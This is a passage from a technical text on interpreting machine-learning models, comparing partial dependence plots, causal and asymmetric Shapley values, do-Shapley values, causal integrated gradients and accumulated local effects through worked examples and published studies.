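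A linear model fitted to unlimited data from this system would be about −0.68P + 0.80F plus a constant. Its PD for P is a falling straight line. Its total dependence is −0.68P + 1.60P³ plus a constant, which is curved even though the model is linear, because funding depends nonlinearly on income. The PD curve for the random forest that Loftus and colleagues fitted rose with P, although the true direct effect is negative. P and F are so closely related in the training data that part of funding's effect probably appears in the forest as an effect of income. The plots describe the forest correctly, but anyone who took its direct dependence for the direct effect on salaries would get the sign wrong.

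The same reversal between total and direct dependence appears in measurements of proteins in human cells, for which biologists have published a causal graph. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein, p44/42. As the level of another protein, PKA, increases, the predicted level of p44/42 falls in the PD plot but rises in the total dependence plot. A biologist trying to raise p44/42 would draw opposite conclusions from the two plots, and would still need an experiment to check whether the network's predictions hold in real cells.

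An explanatory causal model can also include a variable that is not an input to f. If gender influences several inputs of a hiring model, the analyst can plot how predictions depend on gender through those inputs. A PD plot cannot show this because its curve is flat for any variable that is not an input.

### Shapley values that follow the graph

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, apply the same idea to a single prediction. They use the value function

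v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention sets the real-world features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) spells out how to average over the remaining features: those downstream of S follow their distribution under the intervention, and the others keep their usual distribution.

If x1 causes x2 in the ten-row example, then for the case (1,1), v is 15 for the empty set, 26 for x1, 25 for x2 and 30 for both. It is 25 for x2 because setting an effect doesn't change its cause. So x1 adds 11 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 8. Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into two parts. The direct part is the change in the average prediction when the feature is set to its value and the distribution of the features not yet set stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution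 shifts in response. Of the 8 points for x1, 5 are direct and 3 are indirect. The total to be divided is still 15, so x2 gets 7 instead of the 10 it gets with PD.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) kept the conditional value function but allowed only orders in which known causes join before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, which they consider too restrictive because if one feature fully determines another, the two are equally informative, but a user may want to credit only the cause. When x1 causes x2, the single permitted order gives 11 to x1 and 4 to x2. The next table compares the methods, with the share of x1 first.

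| Causal graph | PD | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 5 and 10 | 6.5 and 8.5 | 8 and 7 | 11 and 4 |
| x2 causes x1 | 5 and 10 | 6.5 and 8.5 | 3.5 and 11.5 | 2 and 13 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 5 and 10 | 6.5 and 8.5 | 5 and 10 | 6.5 and 8.5 |

In the last row, neither feature comes before the other, so asymmetric values are the same as ordinary conditional values. They attribute part of x2's effect to x1, although setting x1 would not change x2. Heskes and colleagues make this criticism, which is sound if the aim is to describe interventions.

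Heskes and colleagues show that asymmetric values can also change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent fair coins differ and 0 if they match. When the output is 1, each coin gets a value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first coin precedes the second, the first coin's value becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1/2, although the data and the model are the same. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

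Frye and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share with ordinary Shapley values and the largest share with asymmetric ones, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The method needed only this rough ordering, but it uses conditional averages, so the result shows how much knowing a person's sex helps to predict the network's output before the later features are known. Calling this the effect of sex also assumes that nothing else, such as how people were selected for the survey, links sex to those features.

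Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius. PD explained both predictions in nearly the same way, attributing them to the temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values put most weight on the season. Causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both, so the explanation reflected that 13 degrees is mild for December and cool for October. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain events, which is by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances, but they say this psychological claim still needs user studies.

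Methods also differ on whether x2 should get credit for the part of its value that x1 caused. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) aims to credit each feature only with its exogenous influence, which is what the feature contributes, directly and indirectly, beyond what its causes passed on to it. Causal Shapley values are a compromise, because x2 comes first in half the orders and then gets credit for its whole value, including the part that x1 caused.

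### From the prediction to the outcome

Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, replace the prediction with the outcome itself:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

The change looks minor but matters a lot when a feature is an effect of the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both the breakfast and the disease:

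glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, so both have a do-Shapley value of zero. But a model that predicts diabetes uses both. For a given glucose reading, diabetes is less likely after a large breakfast, because the meal explains part of the reading. The model's causal Shapley values for breakfast carbohydrates are therefore negative.

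Martin and Haufe say that this result "falsely" indicates that carbohydrates matter. The result is wrong about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, which lowers its estimate when the breakfast value is larger. Martin and Haufe want a measure that gives a share to glucose, which is informative about the disease, but not to breakfast, which is uninformative on its own. Their solution conditions on the feature of interest and intervenes on the others, so the effect of adding X_j to S is E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]. Breakfast then gets a share of zero and glucose gets a nonzero share, but the shares no longer generally add up to the total.

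When the features do cause the outcome, do-Shapley values give the total effects needed to answer policy questions. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) use the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority, where age influences education and education influences seniority. PD changes education but leaves seniority unchanged. Conditioning on education changes the distributions of both seniority and age, although granting someone a degree does not alter their age. Back-door adjustment for age alone gives the total effect of education, because it lets seniority change with education.

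Each set S can need its own formula, and n features have 2ⁿ sets. Parafita and colleagues train a single causal model of the whole system, using a known graph, and simulate every intervention in it, so they don't have to derive the formulas. This works for any effect that the graph and the data distribution together determine, because all causal models with that graph and distribution give the same value for it, even if their equations differ.

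In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of simulations. Suppose X1 affects the outcome only through X3. Once an intervention has set X3, setting X1 as well makes no difference, so the sets {X3} and {X1, X3} have the same value. The researchers group all sets that must have the same value for this reason and compute one value per group. In a chain of 20 features, where each causes the next and the last causes the outcome, the 1,048,576 sets fall into 21 groups. In the worst graphs, every set is its own group, so grouping doesn't reduce the number of values to compute. The graphs they learned from real datasets mostly fell between these extremes.

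They also prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone can be determined from the data and the graph, so can the effect of setting any combination. An analyst can therefore check each of the n features before starting, instead of discovering later that the effect of one of the 2ⁿ combinations cannot be determined. The proof assumes the graph is correct, so these checks cannot detect errors in it.

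### Causal integrated gradients

Even with such shortcuts, Shapley values are slow to compute when a model has thousands of inputs. Integrated gradients is a faster method for models such as neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. It moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline case to the case being explained, and credits each input with the change in output that its own movement produces along that line. The credits add up to the difference between the predictions for the two cases, but they include only direct effects.

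*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lets the movement of one feature depend on the movement of its causes. The method trains a simple model to predict each feature from its direct causes in a given graph. It credits the predicted part of a feature's movement to those causes and the rest to the feature itself. For example, let f = x2 and x2 = a·x1 + noise, with a baseline of zero. Then x1 receives a·x1 and x2 receives x2 − a·x1. Asymmetric Shapley values give the same division if both features have a mean of zero. The basic version passes indirect credit only from a feature to its direct causes, and an extension covers longer causal paths.

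In simulations with a known causal system, Michiels and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true effect on the model's output. For features with no causes in the system, the new method matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours, while the new method took minutes. Both methods received the system's true equations, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if the causal graph were in doubt.

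A harder test used blood cells that researchers had either exposed to interferon, an immune signal, or left alone. Nobody knows the full causal graph for these cells, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a database of known gene regulation. Their method ranked the regulating genes that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients did, while the ordinary method was better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. One would expect this from a method that moves credit from effects to their causes. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether a biologist is looking for regulators or for markers of exposure.

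### Random signs

So far we have assumed that once we know the graph, we know what to credit. Zhao tests this with a puzzle. Let X1 and X2 be independent random signs, each 1 or −1 with probability one half, and let f = X2. Suppose that X2 was generated as X1 × X2′, where X2′ is another independent random sign. The output is then X1 × X2′, so reversing X1 always reverses the output, even though X1 seems to play no part in f.

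X1 and X2 are independent and have the same joint distribution in both versions, so the PD and conditional curves for X1 are flat at zero in both. Zhao argues that the output is the same variable in the two versions but responds differently to an intervention. After X1 is set to x1, the output is X2 in the first version and x1 × X2′ in the second.

The puzzle is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to an input that never changes the output. The axiom gives X1 zero when the output is written as a function of X1 and X2, because that function does not depend on X1. It does not apply when the output is written as a function of X1 and X2′, because that function does depend on X1. The results differ because the first function describes changing X1 with X2 fixed, while the second describes changing X1 with X2′ fixed and letting X2 respond. The axiom is sound for each function, but it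 does not determine which one an analyst should explain.

Causal Shapley values can also miss an effect. In the second version, the causal Shapley value of X1 is zero, even though X1 has a large effect on every case. Setting X1 leaves the average output at zero, because X2′ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and once X2 is set as well, X1 makes no difference. Since the average output stays at zero, the average total dependence curve is also flat. Only the individual lines in a total dependence plot show the effect, as half of them rise from −1 to 1 and the other half fall.

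Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, propose a measure that does register it. They redraw one cause at random, keep the other independent sources of variation fixed, and compare the new output with the old:

explainability = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y))

where Y′ is the output after the redraw. For X1 this is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. The difficulty is that the measure depends on what would have happened to the same case under another value of X1, which nobody observes. Even an experiment would not help here. Whichever sign an experimenter gives to X1, X2 is 1 half the time and −1 half the time in both versions. Gao and Zhao therefore need an extra assumption about how each case would respond before they can estimate a single value from data.

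Crediting indirect effects also conflicts with the dummy axiom in a more ordinary example. Gao and Zhao imagine a weather model and a television presenter who repeats its forecast. If a program takes only the presenter's report as input, PD gives the presenter all the credit. They argue that the weather model deserves the credit because only it can forecast. But the weather model's output is not an input to the program, so crediting it would violate the axiom.

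Michiels and colleagues openly accept this violation for features upstream of one that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues nominally keep the axiom by applying it to v, so that only a feature with neither a direct nor an indirect contribution must get zero. Neither method guarantees that an unused input gets zero, which is the guarantee Janzing and colleagues used to argue against conditioning. Both depart from it less than conditioning does, because they give an unused feature credit only if it causes a feature that the model uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a person's race should still look at the direct part alone.

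### When nobody knows the graph

The most common objection to all these methods is that analysts rarely know the causal graph. Some methods don't require the full graph. Heskes and colleagues require only an ordering of groups of features, such as season before weather, and whether the features in each group are related through a hidden common cause or by influencing one another. Setting one feature leaves the rest of its group unchanged in the first case, but not in the second. The *shapr* software computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values from this kind of ordering. A single total dependence plot requires even less, since the analyst only has to model the features downstream of the one on the axis.

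Another response is to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this, then weights features by the strength of their estimated direct and indirect effects. But data alone often can't determine which way an arrow points. The ten rows, for example, fit "x1 causes x2" and "x2 causes x1" equally well. Frye and colleagues also note that methods for discovering causal graphs vary widely in performance.

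Michiels and colleagues removed, added and reversed arrows in the causal graph before computing their attributions. Missing and reversed arrows made the results worse, but extra arrows did almost no damage, probably because the model trained on the data gives a superfluous cause little weight. A hidden common cause is harder to deal with, because its influence is counted in the direct effects of the features it acts on.

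Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curve under several candidate graphs and showing the range. In the salary example, a sceptic might doubt that parental income affects school funding. If that arrow is removed from the graph, income has no indirect effect, and its total dependence curve is the PD curve. The plot then shows a band between the PD curve and the original total dependence curve, so the reader can see how much of the conclusion depends on the disputed arrow. Loftus and colleagues also apply this method to real data, using candidate graphs produced by a discovery algorithm.

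Reporting this band answers the objection well when the candidate graphs agree on the direction of a curve, and it shows the disagreement when they do not. But the band is not a confidence region, and it covers only the graphs the analyst included. In the ten-row example, leaving out the graph with both an arrow from x1 to x2 and a hidden common cause would narrow the range from 6–26 to 10–22.

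## The objection from feature combinations that never occur

PD has another problem, even when the causal graph is correct. To plot the PD of holding a driving licence, we enter "yes" in every row of the data, including those for six-year-olds. The model returns a prediction for any input, so it returns one for a six-year-old with a licence, although its training data had no such case and it will probably never be used on one. PD gives this prediction the same weight as any other. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid such averages. The conditional curve avoids the problem because it uses only rows that exist.

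The share of PD's weight that falls on impossible cases depends on the plotted value. Suppose the plotted feature is whether a person has a driving licence, and a fifth of the people in the data are too young to drive. The share is then a fifth at "yes" and zero at "no", since people of any age can lack a licence.

With continuous features, the combinations are usually rare rather than impossible. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, 99.9 per cent of cases with x1 = 2 have an x2 between about 0.4 and 3.2. PD at x1 = 2 takes x2 from its overall distribution, where 64 per cent of values lie outside that range. At x1 = 0, 15 per cent lie outside the equivalent range, so PD extrapolates most at extreme values of x1.

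### Three models that agree on every case

The objection raises a more fundamental problem than poor predictions for unusual cases. We can compare three models that use the two binary features from before, which are always equal and are 1 in half the cases. In these models, c is any number.

| (x1, x2) | Share of cases | f = x1 | f = x2 | f = x1 + c·x1(1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
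| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + c |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For each case that can occur, all three models give the same prediction. The conditional curve for x1 uses only those cases, so it rises from 0 to 1 for every model. PD at x1 = 1 is the average of the predictions at (1,1) and (1,0), and PD at x1 = 0 is the average of those at (0,0) and (0,1). When x1 goes from 0 to 1, PD therefore rises by 1 for the first model, by 0 for the second and by 1 + c/2 for the third.

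We can give this last number any value by changing c. Setting c = −2 gives a slope of 0, and setting c = 198 gives a slope of 100. We can't determine which slope is right from any dataset drawn from this population, however large, because the three models make identical predictions on every training and test row.

The same construction works for other data. For a value x_S, let B be the settings of X_C that occur in the population but never together with x_S, and let q be the share of cases with a setting in B. If we add k/q to f wherever X_S = x_S and X_C is in B, PD(x_S) rises by k, while the predictions for all cases that can occur stay the same. Therefore, if q is greater than zero, the data cannot determine PD(x_S).

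The damage is limited if the predictions are bounded. When f is a probability, its values on B lie between 0 and 1, so PD(x_S) can vary by at most q. If the licence model predicts the probability of an accident, the data determine its PD at "yes" to within an interval of width 0.2.

If the odd combinations are rare but do occur, the data determine PD in principle, but a good test score is weak evidence that a model's PD is accurate. Suppose that (1,0) and (0,1) each occur in one case in a thousand. A model that is wrong by 1 at (1,0) and right everywhere else has a mean squared error only 0.001 higher than a perfect model's, but its PD at x1 = 1 is wrong by 0.5.

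Frye and colleagues make the argument for any number of features. If d hidden factors generate n features with almost no noise, the features satisfy n − d equations. The data manifold is the region where these equations hold. In the example, one factor generates two features and the equation is x1 − x2 = 0. Because x1 − x2 is zero for every real case, adding a multiple of it to either input changes the function without changing its prediction for any real case.

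Someone could use this freedom to deceive an auditor. With c = −2, the third model's PD curve for x1 is flat and its PD Shapley value for x1 is zero at both (0,0) and (1,1), even though the function uses x1 and its output equals x1 in every case that occurs. The ICE curves would show the dependence on x1, because the curve for x2 = 1 rises by 1 and the curve for x2 = 0 falls by 1.

Frye and colleagues tried something similar on census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the entry for sex. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. Its PD Shapley value for sex was zero, whereas the conditional values were similar for the two networks.

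The zero correctly describes a network that has stopped responding to the entry for sex. But an auditor could take it to mean that the network now treats men and women differently from before, when almost every decision is the same. The model with c = −2 is a harder case for PD, because the effect is zero there even though the function still uses the input.

### What forests and neural networks do outside their data

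Most analysts work with an ordinary fitted model rather than a deceptive one, and they need to know how it behaves where data are scarce. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) examines this for PD, ICE curves and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one column, runs the model again and measures how much its error grows. Shuffling creates the same kind of unlikely feature combinations that a PD plot uses. In a model with both sex and pregnancy as features, the shuffled rows would include pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

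Hooker and colleagues separate two objections that critics often treat as one. The first is that these methods ignore correlation between features even when the function is known exactly. They say that whether this is appropriate depends on the application. The second objection, which they test, is that a function estimated from data can be badly wrong at unlikely feature combinations.

Linear models provide a baseline. In a fitted linear model, a feature's PD slope equals its coefficient, and its permutation importance is proportional to the square of that coefficient, however correlated the features are. If the true relationship is linear and a flexible model ranks the features differently, the difference must come from the flexible model's estimates.

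In their main simulation, Hooker and colleagues used ten features between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had coefficient 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x1 and x2 depended on each other. The researchers fitted random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models to 2,000 cases at a time. When x1 and x2 were independent, the feature ranking was correct for every model. When their correlation parameter was 0.9, x1 and x2 ranked above the three other features with coefficient 1 in the forests and networks, and often above the feature with coefficient 1.2. The ranking was still correct for the linear models.

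They then varied the correlation and the sample size, from 100 to 5,000 cases. With weak correlation, the exaggeration disappeared as the sample grew. With strong correlation, it shrank but was still present at 5,000 cases.

A smaller simulation shows how the forest goes wrong. The outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect, and the two features again have a correlation parameter of 0.9. The 200 cases lie along a diagonal band, so the corner with high x1 and low x2 is empty. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that fall in the same box as the new row. A box that covers the empty corner must also contain some training cases, which may come from where both features are high or from where both are low. Some trees therefore predict a high outcome in that corner and others a low one, so the forest's average is in between. Inside the band, the forest's predictions correctly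 depend only on x1, but outside it they also change with x2.

Neural networks have a different fault. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed more at points farther from the band. They compare this to a high-degree polynomial, which swings widely outside the range of its data. In the ICE plots, the curves for both kinds of model followed the true relationship fairly well where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere.

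These results are stronger evidence against permutation importance than against PD. Importance depends on the size of the errors, so predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low both inflate it. PD averages the predictions, so errors of opposite sign can partly cancel. Hooker and colleagues report that in the ten-feature simulation, the forests' PD curves for x1 looked less flattened at the ends when x1 and x2 were correlated than when they were not.

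But this cancellation is not guaranteed in PD. In the simulation with two features, the forest's predictions are too low throughout the corner with high x1 and too high throughout the opposite corner. Errors like these flatten the PD curve of x1 and give x2 a slope it should not have.

### Shapley values from spliced rows

A PD curve changes one feature per row, but a PD Shapley value also takes larger sets of features from the case being explained and fills in the rest from another row. A single explanation may therefore mix two quite different cases in many proportions. Frye and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits, in which some pixels of one digit are laid over another. Their classifier gave informative predictions for such images only when nearly all the pixels came from the original image.

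They also built a test with a known answer. Each of 10,000 simulated cases has 20 features, which are noisy readings of a hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of cases, the first five features read the opposite value from the other 15, which makes the case an outlier. An outlier detector identified these cases with 100 per cent accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. PD failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditioning failed much less often at every noise level.

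Frye and colleagues blame the model's uncontrolled behaviour outside its data, but the detector's behaviour there seems quite reasonable. A spliced row often combines readings from a case with hidden value 0 and a case with hidden value 1. This breaks the usual pattern, so the detector is right to flag the row. PD reflects the detector's behaviour accurately here, but it explains the outlier by comparing it with rows that are mostly outliers themselves. The five odd features don't stand out against that background, and a better detector would not change this.

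Another of Frye and colleagues' examples depends even less on extrapolation. They add up each feature's Shapley values over a whole dataset to measure its share of the model's accuracy. In their simulated data, severe disease leads to more intensive treatment, and treatment slightly lowers the risk of death for patients of equal severity. PD gives treatment a negative share. We should expect this from a treatment that works, because it lowers the predicted risk of the patients who receive it, and those patients die most often. Frye and colleagues call the negative share an error because it suggests that the feature makes the model worse. The example shows that PD shares are not shares of accuracy, but it does not show that PD misdescribes the model.

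### Young drivers in French motor insurance

Richman and Wüthrich compare the two curves on 678,007 records of French motor insurance policies, using a neural network that predicts how often a driver will make a claim. The features include the driver's age and the bonus-malus level, a rating that falls after years without a claim and rises after claims. The best level is 50 per cent, and no driver under 25 has reached it. The PD of age still combines an age of 18 with the bonus-malus level of every policy, including those at 50 per cent.

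The PD and conditional curves look fairly similar for the bonus-malus level, the network's most important feature. For age, they differ clearly among young drivers, and the conditional curve lies close to the observed claim frequencies. Richman and Wüthrich conclude that PD may not be reasonable at these ages. The network could give any prediction for an 18-year-old at the 50 per cent level, and no past claims exist to check it against.

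This last point is correct, but the gap between the curves does not measure the extrapolation error. Young drivers have worse bonus-malus levels than older ones. The conditional curve includes the effect of those levels and PD leaves it out, so the curves would differ even if the network's predictions were right for every combination. We also should not expect PD to match the observed frequencies, since only the conditional curve estimates them.

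Conditioning can also mislead with these data. Richman and Wüthrich measured how much the network's error on new policies grows when they remove one feature and average over it conditionally. The error rose by 4.50 per cent for the bonus-malus level and by 0.04 per cent for the population density where the driver lives, and it fell by 0.01 per cent for the area code. Density and area code each look useless because each nearly determines the other. Together they matter more than the car's power or its type of fuel, so dropping both because of these figures would be a mistake.

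### How hard it is to condition

Critics of PD usually recommend conditioning on observed values. Defenders reply that nobody knows the conditional distributions, but this reply is weak for a curve of one feature. Richman and Wüthrich computed the conditional curve for age by averaging the predictions for all drivers of the same age, and got a result close to that of their more elaborate method.

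Shapley values are much harder to estimate, because they condition on every set of features. With 28 features there are about 268 million sets. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, notes that very few researchers have even tried to estimate a distribution conditional on more than three features. Few rows resemble the case on many features at once, so an average over close matches is erratic. Averaging over looser matches is steadier but less accurate. If we loosen the matching until every row counts equally, we get PD.

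Aas and colleagues tested several ways of estimating conditional Shapley values. In one experiment, they simulated ten skewed features with many extreme values, trained boosted trees on them and compared each method's estimates with the exact values.

| How the method fills in the missing features | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| From their overall distribution (PD) | 1.182 |
| SHAP's method for trees | 1.181 |
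| From a normal distribution joined to the observed shape of each feature | 0.526 |
| From a fitted normal distribution | 0.377 |
| From all rows, weighted by similarity to the case | 0.307 |
| From similar rows if at most three features are known, otherwise from a normal distribution | 0.199 |

The best method reduced the error to about a sixth of PD's, so useful estimates are possible with ten features. But the experiment does not show that PD is the wrong quantity to compute, because the benchmark was conditional. This is clearest in the experiments with a linear outcome and a fitted linear model. Such a model predicts well even at feature combinations absent from its training data, so extrapolation does no harm. PD still scored worse than the other methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05, because of what the benchmark measures. Janzing and colleagues' tests had the opposite bias because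 they used the PD value as the benchmark.

On real data, nobody knows the exact conditional values. Aas and colleagues explained predictions of mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. PD and their best conditional method gave similar values for features that were almost independent of the others, but could disagree completely for strongly dependent features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most with conditioning lowered it most with PD. This shows that the choice of method can reverse an explanation, but not which explanation that customer should receive.

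Frye and colleagues found a way to compare estimates without knowing the exact values. They hide some of the features, estimate v(S) from the rest and measure the squared difference from the model's full prediction. The conditional average has the smallest expected error, so a lower error means a better estimate of it. One dataset recorded whether people had taken each of ten drugs, and a random forest predicted whether they had also taken LSD. With only ten yes-or-no features, the researchers could find exact matches in the data. Estimates from these matches had an error of 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 for PD.

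They tried two methods that also work on larger problems. One trains a neural network to generate plausible values for the hidden features. Its error was 0.0536, so it closed only about half the gap between PD and exact matching. The other trains a network to predict the model's output directly from the visible features. Its error was 0.0441, almost as good as exact matching, but a new network must be trained for every model. The direct method was again the best on three larger datasets. Exact matching was impossible there, so we can't tell how close the direct method came to the true conditional averages.

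Richman and Wüthrich likewise train one network to estimate the conditional average for every set of features. The network matched the original model's accuracy when given all features and the average prediction when given none, and its plots for single features agreed with the data. A Shapley value also depends on the many sets that contain more than one feature but not all of them. These are harder to estimate, and the checks do not cover them.

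### What the replies achieve

Defenders of PD can reply that x1, x2 and x1 + c·x1(1 − x2) are different functions, and that an explanation of a model should tell them apart. If x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors, and the second sensor fails and reports 0 when both should report 1, the model x1 still outputs 1, the model x2 outputs 0 and the third model outputs 1 + c. An engineer choosing between the models needs to know this but cannot learn it from the conditional curve, which is the same for all three. The data do not determine PD, but this is not a defect for anyone who wants to describe the function itself, because the analyst can run the function on any input.

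The reply justifies examining the model outside its data, but it doesn't justify averaging the results as PD does. At x1 = 1, PD gives half its weight to the failed sensor, however rarely sensors fail. The average can also hide whether a model uses x1. The PD curve for x1 is flat both for the model with c = −2, which uses x1, and for the model x2, which does not. The engineer would learn more from the ICE curves or from feeding a simulated failure into each model.

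The reply does not help someone who wants to learn about the outcome. All three models fit the observations equally well, so the slope of the PD curve depends on which one the learning algorithm produces. This is the same problem that causal estimates face when the overlap condition fails, and the only remedies are to obtain cases with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 or to assume something about them.

Another defence is that extrapolation is a fault of the data or the model, not of PD. This works well against Hooker and colleagues' simulations, in which every combination of features can occur, even if rarely. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, and a model of the right form avoided it altogether. The defence fails when the combinations are impossible, because nobody can collect data on licensed six-year-olds. It also does little to help an analyst who has to explain a model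 already in use, since an ordinary PD plot does not mark which parts of the curve depend on extrapolation.

The difficulty of conditioning is a good reason to distrust conditional Shapley values when there are many dependent features, but it doesn't make PD more reliable. More data also improves estimates of a conditional average, while PD at a value with impossible combinations stays as uncertain as before.

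Finally, a combination that never occurred in training may occur later. If French insurers began to let young drivers inherit their parents' bonus-malus level, some 18-year-olds would soon be at 50 per cent, and the network's predictions would affect their premiums. The insurer would have good reason to look at those predictions before the change, although it would still need new claims data to check them.

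## Accumulated local effects and other methods that stay near the data

PD sets the feature of interest to every plotted value in every case, even when the resulting combination of feature values is far from any in the data. The conditional curve leaves each case at its observed values, so it attributes to one feature what correlated features contribute. Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative to both. Like PD, ALE changes the feature in each case, but only by a small amount.

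### How ALE works

To compute an ALE curve, the analyst takes five steps:

1. Split the range of the feature of interest into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, run the model with the feature set to the lower end of the case's own interval and again with it set to the upper end. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences within each interval.
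4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its mean over the cases is zero.

Take the model f = x1x2 and four cases, with the range of x1 split at 1.

| Case | x1 | x2 | Interval | f at lower end | f at upper end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1.4 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
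| D | 1.9 | 4 | 1 to 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The average change is 1.5 in the first interval and 3 in the second, so before centring the ALE curve is 0 at x1 = 0, 1.5 at x1 = 1 and 4.5 at x1 = 2. PD moves all four cases across both intervals, so its curve rises by 2.25, the mean of x2, in each. Case A, which has a low x1 and a low x2, affects the PD curve between 1 and 2 but not the ALE curve there.

As the intervals become narrower, the sum becomes an integral. For a smooth model,

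ALE(x_S) = ∫ E[ ∂f(z, X_C)/∂z | X_S = z ] dz − constant

where z runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x_S. The derivative is the local effect, the rate at which the prediction changes when only the feature of interest changes. ALE averages it over the cases that have the value z, which are the same cases that the conditional curve uses. The difference is that the conditional curve averages the predictions themselves. For trees, whose predictions jump, Apley defines ALE by the differences in step 3 instead of derivatives.

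The integral shows why ALE excludes the contributions of correlated features. If the model is additive, f = g(x_S) + h(x_C), the local effect at z is the slope of g for every case, and h drops out. Integrating the slopes recovers g up to a constant. PD also recovers g up to a constant, so the two curves have the same shape for additive models, however strongly the features depend on each other. They also have the same shape for every model if X_S is independent of X_C, because the cases with X_S = z then have the same distribution of X_C as all cases. If the model does not use X_S, every local effect is zero and the ALE curve is flat.

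ALE also limits extrapolation, since no case moves farther than the width of its interval. The altered cases stay near the data, but they may still be combinations that never occur. Suppose two continuous features are always equal. The models f = x1 and f = x2 then give the same prediction for every case that can occur, yet the ALE curve for x1 has slope 1 for the first model and slope 0 for the second, because any change to x1 alone produces an impossible combination. ALE therefore needs some independent variation in the feature of interest, though much less than PD does.

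Computing an ALE curve takes only two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, whereas PD takes one per case for each plotted value. On a dataset of 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals, Apley's ALE plots took under a second each and the PD plots about five seconds. For surfaces over two features, PD took about eight minutes and ALE still took less than a second. Because ALE accumulates effects along an order, it is less convenient for features such as country or occupation. The analyst has to order the categories first, and the curve can depend on that order.

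### Three curves for a product

When features interact and depend on each other, PD, ALE and the conditional curve can all differ. If f = x1x2 again, but the features are now standard normal with correlation r, the PD of x1 is flat at zero and the conditional curve is r x1². For ALE, the local effect of x1 is x2, and the mean of x2 among cases with x1 = z is rz. Integrating this from 0 to x1 gives r x1²/2, which becomes r(x1² − 1)/2 after centring. The values for r = 0.8 are as follows.

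| x1 | PD | ALE before centring | Conditional curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

ALE is half the conditional curve because it includes only the effect of increasing x1 with x2 unchanged. At x1 = 1, this effect accounts for 0.8 of the conditional curve's slope of 1.6. The other 0.8 arises because cases with a higher x1 also tend to have a higher x2.

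The three curves measure different things. PD is flat because increasing x1 in every row raises the prediction for as many rows as it lowers it. The conditional curve compares predictions for different rows. The slope of the ALE curve at a given x1 is the average effect of a small increase in x1 on the predictions for rows with that value. This slope is negative on the left, where x2 tends to be negative, and positive on the right.

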